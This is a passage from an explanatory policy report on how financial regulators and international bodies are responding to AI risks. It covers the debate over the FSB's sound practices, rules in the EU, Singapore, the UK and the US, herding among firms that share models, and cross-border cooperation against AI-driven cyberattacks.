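Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chaired the FSB committee responsible for the practices. At an FSB event in July, she said she wanted to finish them in 2026 as part of the American presidency of the G20 (Bowman (2026), in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*). She also argued there against applying the same level of scrutiny to every institution. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, summarizes her position as a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses. ICBA's *Fed's Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026) reports her saying that what suits large institutions with complex AI is "not appropriate for smaller institutions with less complex AI uses".

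Fixed costs are a good reason to agree with Bowman. Suppose it costs $200,000 to document and test an AI tool to the standard a supervisor expects. That is two cents per customer for a bank with 10 million customers, but $10 per customer for a bank with 20,000, which may be more than the tool would save. The small bank then goes without the tool or sells itself to a larger bank. Bowman also argues that AI can help bring more people into the financial system, as PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion* reports, so rules that slow its adoption could hurt people who find it hard to borrow.

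GFMA (2026) sets out the industry's case most fully. The Global Financial Markets Association, whose three member bodies represent financial firms in Europe, Asia and North America, supports the sound practices as long as they remain optional. Banks already have procedures for validating models, checking suppliers and protecting data, and GFMA thinks a separate set for AI would mostly duplicate them. It worries that an examiner will read one of the FSB's case studies and expect every bank to copy it. It also says that for low-risk uses, automated monitoring may work better than a person who approves everything as a formality.

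GFMA warns that rigid rules for a particular technology would soon be out of date. The FSB's own drafting supports this, since the "synthetic employees" idea, which GFMA had asked it to drop, lasted four months. If supervisors had made the idea binding in June, banks might have spent the summer setting up staff-style records for their AI systems to comply with a concept the FSB later dropped.

GFMA's other main argument is that failing to adopt AI is itself a risk. The FSB's draft had already made this point, using the example of a firm that is less able to monitor fraud. Suppose criminals attempt $100 million of fraud against a bank each year. The bank's old fraud-detection rules stop 60% of it, and a new AI system would stop 75%. If approval takes a year longer than necessary, the delay costs $15 million, which will not appear in any regulator's accounts.

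Almost everyone accepts this argument. The IIF's *Response to Consultation*, from another global industry body, welcomes it, and so do campaigners for tighter rules. The argument supports approving useful tools quickly, above all defensive ones, but gives much less support to letting an agent trade or lend without limits, where delay mainly means lost profit.

GFMA asked the FSB to say more about monitoring agents after launch, so it does not want less oversight everywhere. It argued that approval beforehand is not enough because an agent's abilities can change once it is in use.

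### The case for firmer rules

In a January 2026 report, British MPs on the Treasury Committee said that regulators' "wait and see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee called for stress tests and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers must do to assure themselves that it is safe.

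The MPs wanted regulators to explain existing rules, which is a more modest request than the criticism suggests, and much of the industry wants the same. *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, from the British financial industry body TheCityUK, says members need more clarity on how the rules apply to specific uses, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some would like worked examples, while others want clarification only where there is evidence of a problem.

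The American campaign group Better Markets goes further. Its *Response to Consultation* argues that a menu of practices lets each firm choose whatever it was already doing. Firms have the least reason to manage harms to other people, such as customers wrongly rejected by a model or other investors hurt by a wave of selling. The group wants national authorities to turn the practices into expectations "with teeth". A named senior person would be accountable for each high-risk use, even if nobody could explain what the AI did. Firms would also have to justify giving an AI agent full control over customers' money.

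One of its examples is a student lender that paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. According to Better Markets, the lender's AI model used the default rates of applicants' colleges, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges even if they had strong credit. The case supports both sides, because the state could act without AI-specific rules, as the lighter-touch camp would expect, but it acted after the lender had already made the decisions.

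Better Markets and Bowman both want to protect small banks, but they disagree about what should determine the level of scrutiny. Bowman would consider both a bank's size and its risk. Better Markets thinks the risk of each use of AI should set the minimum scrutiny, whatever the firm's size. The difference matters for a small online lender that approves nearly every loan automatically, because its AI makes decisions that most large banks still leave to people.

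### Which rules are binding?

| Place | Rules or guidance specific to AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act duties for credit scoring and some insurance | Binding, but not until December 2027 |
| Singapore | Proposed guidelines for all financial institutions | Ignoring them carries no penalty in itself, but counts against a firm in supervision |
| UK | Examples of good and poor practice | Not binding, though existing conduct rules are |
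| US (federal) | No dedicated rules for banks' generative AI or agents | Existing lending and consumer laws are binding |

The EU's AI Act is the strictest of these. It classes two financial uses as high-risk: judging individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Whoever develops such a system, including a bank that builds its own, must manage its risks, check its training data, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. A lender or insurer must assess the system's effects on people's rights before first using it, and monitor it once it is in use. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

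These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards that firms need were late. European lenders are already bound by data protection law, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU's top court ruled in December 2023 that a credit bureau's score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

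The high-risk category leaves out fraud detection, loans to companies, and car and home insurance. It also leaves out trading and the management of a bank's cash, which are the uses most likely to threaten financial stability. The EU wrote these rules to protect individuals, so full compliance would do little to prevent a flash crash.

Lawmakers also have to decide which models count as high-risk. In a March 2026 opinion that GFMA quotes, the ECB asked the EU to exclude logistic regression and similar methods because people can see how they work. A bank using a traditional credit score would then be exempt from the high-risk duties, while a bank using decision trees for the same loans would not. This would spare lenders paperwork for models they have used for decades, but a transparent model can also discriminate. The Massachusetts lender could have penalised the same graduates with a logistic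 regression that used the same college default rates.

Singapore's approach is softer than the EU's, though the two are often grouped together. The guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed in November 2025 cover all types of financial institution and AI. A firm would list its AI uses, rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and apply stronger controls to the uses with higher ratings. Breaking an MAS guideline is not an offence, but the MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk, which gives firms a practical reason to comply. The proposal covers more of what matters for financial stability than the EU's AI Act does because it includes trading systems.

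Britain has no AI rulebook for finance. The FCA relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make senior managers personally accountable. The FCA commissioned the Mills Review to look at the future of AI in retail finance, and A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says both regimes will stay as they are. However, the FCA will review which activities it regulates. In October it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervision and from its programmes for testing AI with firms. These examples give firms some of the clarity they wanted, but a firm whose use of AI resembles none of them still has to guess how the rules apply.

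In the United States, bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 and, according to Better Markets, left out generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore don't have to put language models through tests meant for credit scores. But they also have less idea what examiners will accept, which could make cautious banks slower to adopt AI. Bowman seems to think this work is unfinished. In May she said regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future", the ABA Banking Journal reported. Other laws apply whatever technology a bank uses. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific reasons and can't just cite the model's decision.

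The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, has concentrated on helping supervisors and published an AI toolkit for them in May 2026. GFMA notes that IOSCO then turned to how firms in capital markets govern their AI, what they disclose about it, and what records they keep and report. GFMA wants this work to match the FSB's because global firms already face conflicting definitions within some regions. The records may be the most useful part for financial stability, since supervisors need comparable data from many firms to find out which would trade alike.

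### Well-run firms can still act alike

Both camps mostly argue about how each firm should manage its own AI. The 15 funds in the earlier inventory example share a model. Suppose every board has approved its fund's system, independent staff have tested it, and the limit of $50 million an hour is sensible for a fund of that size. The funds could still together sell $750 million in the hour after a false headline without setting off any approval trigger, because each would stay within its limit.

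A stricter rule would help a little. If the supervisor cut each fund's limit to $25 million, the funds could sell only $375 million in total. But if 15 more funds adopted the model, the total would return to $750 million, even though every fund obeyed the stricter rule.

Strict rules can make firms more alike. Suppose ten lenders use ten different models, and each model wrongly rejects between 10% and 12% of good borrowers. A supervisor that insisted on the most accurate model available would push all ten lenders towards the one with the 10% error rate. The other nine lenders would make fewer mistakes, but all ten would reject the same good borrowers.

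Lighter rules for small firms have a similar gap. If 1,000 small banks each lend $100 million a year, none of them matters much to the financial system. But if they all buy the same credit model, $100 billion of lending a year depends on it, and rules based on firm size would still give each bank the least scrutiny.

GFMA describes individual firms' practices as a solid foundation for evaluating whether there are wider risks, such as herding or models that fail together. Better Markets argues, in effect, that a document written for individual firms cannot manage risks that no single firm can see. The two views are compatible. Mapping who depends on what requires firms' records, but someone has to collect and combine them, and no firm can do that for its competitors.

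### Which proposals address the whole system?

Better Markets asks the FSB to update its monitoring to focus on how far firms share models, data and providers, and to run scenario exercises for the whole sector. AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, wants the FSB to make shared dependencies easier to measure. GFMA resists prescriptive rules, but says authorities should treat dependence on a few AI providers as a risk to the system because a single bank has little bargaining power with them. Adrian makes similar requests for system-wide maps and stress tests.

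All of this would help authorities find groups of firms that might act together, but deciding what to do about such a group is harder. A supervisor could hardly order one of the 15 funds to switch to a model the fund considers worse, and it would have no fair way to choose which one. It could instead limit how much the group can sell without approval. If the limit were $600 million an hour, each of 15 funds could sell $40 million, and each of 30 funds could sell $20 million. None of the proposals goes that far, and a fund would reasonably object that its limit depended on which models its rivals had bought.

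Trading pauses, margin requirements, and capital and liquidity buffers avoid this difficulty because they apply whatever model a firm uses, so they work even if the supervisor hasn't noticed that firms are alike. A supervisor that doubts its ability to map AI models therefore has good reason to strengthen these older protections first, even if it regulates each firm's AI lightly.

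## What can countries do together, and what have they done?

A country can set margin rules and trading pauses only for its own markets. Many of the funds that trade there are based abroad, as are many of the cloud companies its banks rely on and the criminals who attack those banks. In April 2026, The News reported that Georgieva believed the world could not yet protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks.

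### Why one country's defences are not enough

In February 2016, hackers broke into the network of Bangladesh's central bank and ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's account. They sent the orders on a Thursday night, just before the weekend in Bangladesh. The New York Fed stopped most of the payments, but $81 million reached a bank in Manila. Bangladesh's request to freeze the money arrived there on a public holiday, and most of it was gone by the time staff acted. The thieves did this without AI, by exploiting weak security in Bangladesh and slow communication between Bangladesh, the United States and the Philippines.

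Adrian and colleagues want countries to coordinate their rules so that resilience does not depend on the "weakest-link jurisdiction". For example, if banks in 20 countries share a payment network, an attacker who breaks in through the one country with poor defences could also disrupt payments in the 19 with good ones.

| Situation | Yearly chance of a break-in, each of the 19 | Yearly chance, the weakest | Chance of at least one break-in |
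|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 20% | 34% |
| The 19 halve their risk | 0.5% | 20% | 27% |
| The weakest halves its risk | 1% | 10% | 26% |

Helping the one weak country does slightly more good than halving the risk in all the others. In reality, a break-in at a large New York bank would do more damage than one at a small bank elsewhere, so rich countries still have to look after their own defences first.

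National supervisors can also miss a trading risk. The 15 funds in the earlier inventory example could sell $750 million in an hour. If three countries have five of the funds each, each supervisor sees only $250 million of possible sales, which may look harmless.

### What cooperation could consist of

The simplest way for countries to cooperate is to share warnings. A bank that spots an attack can describe the method and the software involved without revealing its name, so that banks abroad can block the same attack. Warnings have to arrive quickly, and reports from different countries have to be comparable. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a common format for incident reports, which countries can choose to adopt.

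Nothing as developed exists for the AI that firms use. The three supervisors above could add up their funds' possible sales only if each supervisor recorded the model's name and version. If one supervisor recorded only "language model", its five funds would be missing from the total.

A joint exercise can expose practical problems, such as a bank with nobody on duty during a holiday. It also lets officials practise making decisions that affect other countries. If one country suspends payments to contain an attack, banks in another may run short of cash within hours.

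Countries could also oversee providers together. Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on both the EU's and Britain's lists of critical providers. If 50 countries each ran their own inspections, the companies would answer the same questions 50 times, and a country that bought $20 million of services a year would have little power to demand changes. A shared inspection would be cheaper and give small countries more influence, as long as the inspectors could legally share the results with those countries.

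Finally, governments could arrange for banks to have access to AI for defence. Most banks can't persuade an American developer to give them a model it has withheld from the public, but a government or central bank might be able to vouch for them.

### What countries have done so far

None of the initiatives in the table is legally binding.

| Date | Initiative | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | G7 experts' paper on AI and cyber security | Published advice |
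| 18 May 2026 | G7 cross-border cyber exercise | Completed |
| 17 June 2026 | G7 leaders' statement | Tasks for finance ministries, central banks and cyber experts |
| 23 July 2026 | Meeting of 11 Asia-Pacific central banks | Discussion of AI, plans on scams |
| 31 August 2026 | FSB Chair's letter to the G20 | Recommendations |
| 16 October 2026 | G7 exercises on AI-driven attacks | Announced, without a date |
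| 3 December 2026 | Conference of China's central bank and the IMF | Discussion |

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has done the most practical work. Its Cyber Expert Group advises finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the Bank of Canada (2026), the May exercise simulated a large-scale cyberattack on all seven countries at once. Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors practised a joint response. The G7 also adopted a strategy for running such exercises more often. The announcement doesn't mention AI, so the exercise probably tested coordination more than the ability to respond to the speed of AI-driven attacks.

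The G7's work on AI itself has been mostly advice and requests. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) listed questions for firms and authorities, such as whether their response plans covered AI-enhanced attacks, and said it was not setting "guidance or regulatory expectations". In May 2026 the G7 finance ministers and governors said the expert group was mapping AI's cyber risks and opportunities (G7, 2026). A month later, in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the G7 leaders asked the expert group to share more information "as appropriate", which leaves each country free to decide how much.

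The plan for AI exercises is firmer, but accounts of it differ. Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026) reports that Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said after a G7 meeting in Bangkok that members would hold joint exercises to test the financial system against AI-driven attacks. France, which held the G7 presidency, was more cautious; according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, its communiqué said only that ministers had discussed the risk and ways to strengthen their collective preparedness. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) calls them tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a scenario without touching live systems. InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) adds that private banks might take part, depending on the scenario; without them, the exercises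 would leave out the people who would have to restore payments.

### Bailey's letter to the G20

Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 before they met in Asheville, North Carolina. Much of his two-page letter concerned familiar dangers, including government debt, private credit and investors' growing use of borrowed money, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). But he called cyber risk the most immediate concern that frontier AI raises for the financial system.

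Bailey argued for cooperation because the risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). He added that differences between countries' laws, cyber capability and capacity to recover "may themselves become a source of vulnerability" (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, which quotes him at greatest length). He told firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

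Bailey's most ambitious request was for governments to support the safe release of AI models worldwide. This goes further than the FSB's sound practices, which are only for financial firms. The request is harder to act on, because finance ministers and central bankers rarely have authority over AI developers. The FSB (2026) said it was looking at what it could do within its mandate. By mid-October, he was more optimistic than a month earlier that countries would agree on standards for testing AI. The next G20 meeting is in Miami on 14–15 December.

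### Asia and the December conference

The central bank governors of 11 East Asian and Pacific economies, including China, Japan, Indonesia and Australia, met in Singapore on the day the IMF published the July post. According to their forum's press release (EMEAP, 2026), they considered how AI may affect financial stability and how it could help central banks' own work. The release contains no commitment on AI, but the governors agreed to exchange views more closely on digital fraud.

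The Philippine central bank gave a more favorable account of the results. It described a new task force for sharing information on scams, which the official release doesn't mention, and a meeting the next day where governors and supervisors compared how financial firms use AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Asia-Pacific Central Banks Step Up Cooperation on AI, Scam Prevention*. Thailand and Singapore also signed an anti-fraud agreement alongside the meeting, according to Central Banking's *Asia-Pacific central banks say AI risks require ‘vigilance, agility’* (2026). Scams are a sensible place to start because every country wants to stop them, and a channel for reporting fake investment videos could later carry warnings about other attacks.

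Senior officials from the People's Bank of China and the IMF met with the BIS, other authorities, academics and companies at the conference on 3 December. Yicai's *中国人民银行和国际货币基金组织联合举办“人工智能、货币政策和金融稳定”高级别会议* (2026), which carries the Chinese central bank's summary, lists no joint commitments. The central bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, promised better financing for Chinese AI companies and more research. A second Yicai report says he also planned to extend AI carefully to tasks such as identifying financial risks.

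Pan's warning about cross-border risks was more about AI investment than about AI in trading or cyberattacks. He said some countries relied heavily on risky borrowing to fund AI, whereas China's main model developers relied more on equity. Georgieva addressed the subjects of the July post more directly. She asked for more investment in cyber defence and more complete and timely supervisory data, and said no country could answer these questions alone, according to Ge Weier. The meeting was probably valuable mainly because it included China, which is not in the G7.

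### Emerging and developing economies

Banks in poorer countries use many of the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source programs as banks in rich ones, so they have the same flaws to fix but fewer people to fix them. Adrian and colleagues add that these banks rely more on small vendors that write custom financial software and take longer to release fixes.

Faster attacks do the most harm to banks that are slow to install fixes. Suppose a large bank installs a fix five days after a flaw becomes public. A smaller bank waits 30 days for its vendor to adapt the fix, then spends 15 days testing it. If attackers take 60 days to exploit the flaw, both banks install the fix in time. If AI cuts that to ten days, the large bank is still protected, but the smaller one is exposed for 35 days.

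Custom software offers some protection, because AI is less effective against systems that few people use. But it doesn't protect against flaws in the common software it's built on, and the advantage may shrink as models improve.

A small financial system may also depend more on one service. In Kenya, for example, M-Pesa handles the great majority of mobile-money payments, so a long outage would leave many people with no easy substitute. Adrian and colleagues want poorer countries to concentrate their scarce computing power on the software behind payment systems and other shared infrastructure. If ten countries buy payment software from the same vendor, one thorough search of its code for flaws could protect all ten.

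Access to the best defensive models is harder to arrange. The IMF note warns that these tools may stay concentrated in a few countries and firms. Even euro-area banks initially had no access to Mythos. At their June summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A scheme limited to close allies would leave out most of the countries with the weakest defences.

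If those countries wait for downloadable models to catch up, attackers can get the models on the same day they do. Their banks would miss the benefit of early access, which lets a bank find and fix its flaws before criminals have an equally good tool.

Developing countries also have less say in the response. The FSB's members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and it consults about 70 more through six regional groups. That leaves out close to 100 of the IMF's 191 members. In August the FSB appointed the governor of Saudi Arabia's central bank, Ayman Al-Sayari, to strengthen the regional groups' contribution. Egypt and Kenya supported the G7 leaders' statement, but the leaders assigned the work in it to G7 officials.

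### What the IMF can offer

Almost every country belongs to the IMF, so it is better placed than the G7 or the FSB to reach these countries. Adrian and colleagues say the IMF already covers cyber security in its financial-sector assessments and training. In 2026 its staff published a guide to good cyber supervision, which recommends systematic testing, oversight of suppliers and a strategy for the whole financial sector. An assessor could use the guide to check a country's defences and add questions about AI. In December 2025 the IMF also published a technical manual on regulating AI in securities markets.

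There is little public sign yet that the IMF treats AI as a separate subject in its country assessments. *Austria* (2026), a financial-sector assessment published six days before the July post, lists topics such as liquidity, stress testing and money laundering, but not AI. It came too early to show whether assessors have followed Adrian's advice. If the usual five-year gap holds, Austria's next assessment will be in about 2031, so the IMF would have to use its annual country visits to ask about AI sooner.

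Training can start sooner. The IMF's new Shanghai centre, which organised the December conference, will offer tailored training and do research on questions that matter to middle-income countries, according to Global Neighbours' *IMF Opens Shanghai Center to Deepen Asia-Pacific Ties*. Courses could teach supervisors to map suppliers or run a cyber exercise, but they can't give banks access to frontier models, and newly trained specialists may leave for better-paid jobs at the banks they supervise.

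### What stands in the way

Sharing details of a weakness can help attackers as well as defenders. If each country that learns of an unfixed flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, telling seven countries carries about a 7% risk of a leak, and telling 94 carries a 61% risk. This is a good reason to limit the first warning to a small group, but it leaves other countries exposed for longer. The cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December create the same dilemma. While Anthropic and OpenAI withhold the names of the algorithms, most central banks can't tell which of their systems to replace first.

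Firms have their own reasons not to disclose weaknesses, since a bank that reports a serious one may face a fine, a lawsuit or worried depositors. Governments may want to keep a flaw secret so that their intelligence agencies can use it.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes cooperation harder. American companies have the strongest models, and Chinese developers make the best downloadable ones. Each government has reason to fear that details about its banks' defences would help the other's hackers, and the United States is unlikely to trust China with its most capable cyber models. The two countries could still agree on a common format for reporting incidents or set up an emergency telephone line between their central banks, since these would reveal little about either country's defences.

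Governments also disagree about how much to regulate AI. At the IMF's October meetings in Bangkok, US Treasury Undersecretary Erin Browne said the IMF was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to benefits, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026). The US wanted a joint statement to call AI "super intelligence", a name the German finance minister declined to use.

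Georgieva thought industry self-regulation was appropriate because governments were poorly placed to oversee such a fast-changing technology. But she said it should involve society and key governments, and named the United States, China, India and countries in the AI supply chain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on the same panel that safety testing and disclosure should not be completely voluntary.

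Her staff had been less willing to rely on the industry. In June, Adrian and colleagues wrote that developers' voluntary policies were useful but could not replace internationally coordinated oversight where financial stability may be at stake. The two positions could be reconciled if developers wrote the technical tests and governments made them compulsory. But a group of the countries that build AI would leave out most of those that only use it, including many of the least protected if a model's safeguards fail.
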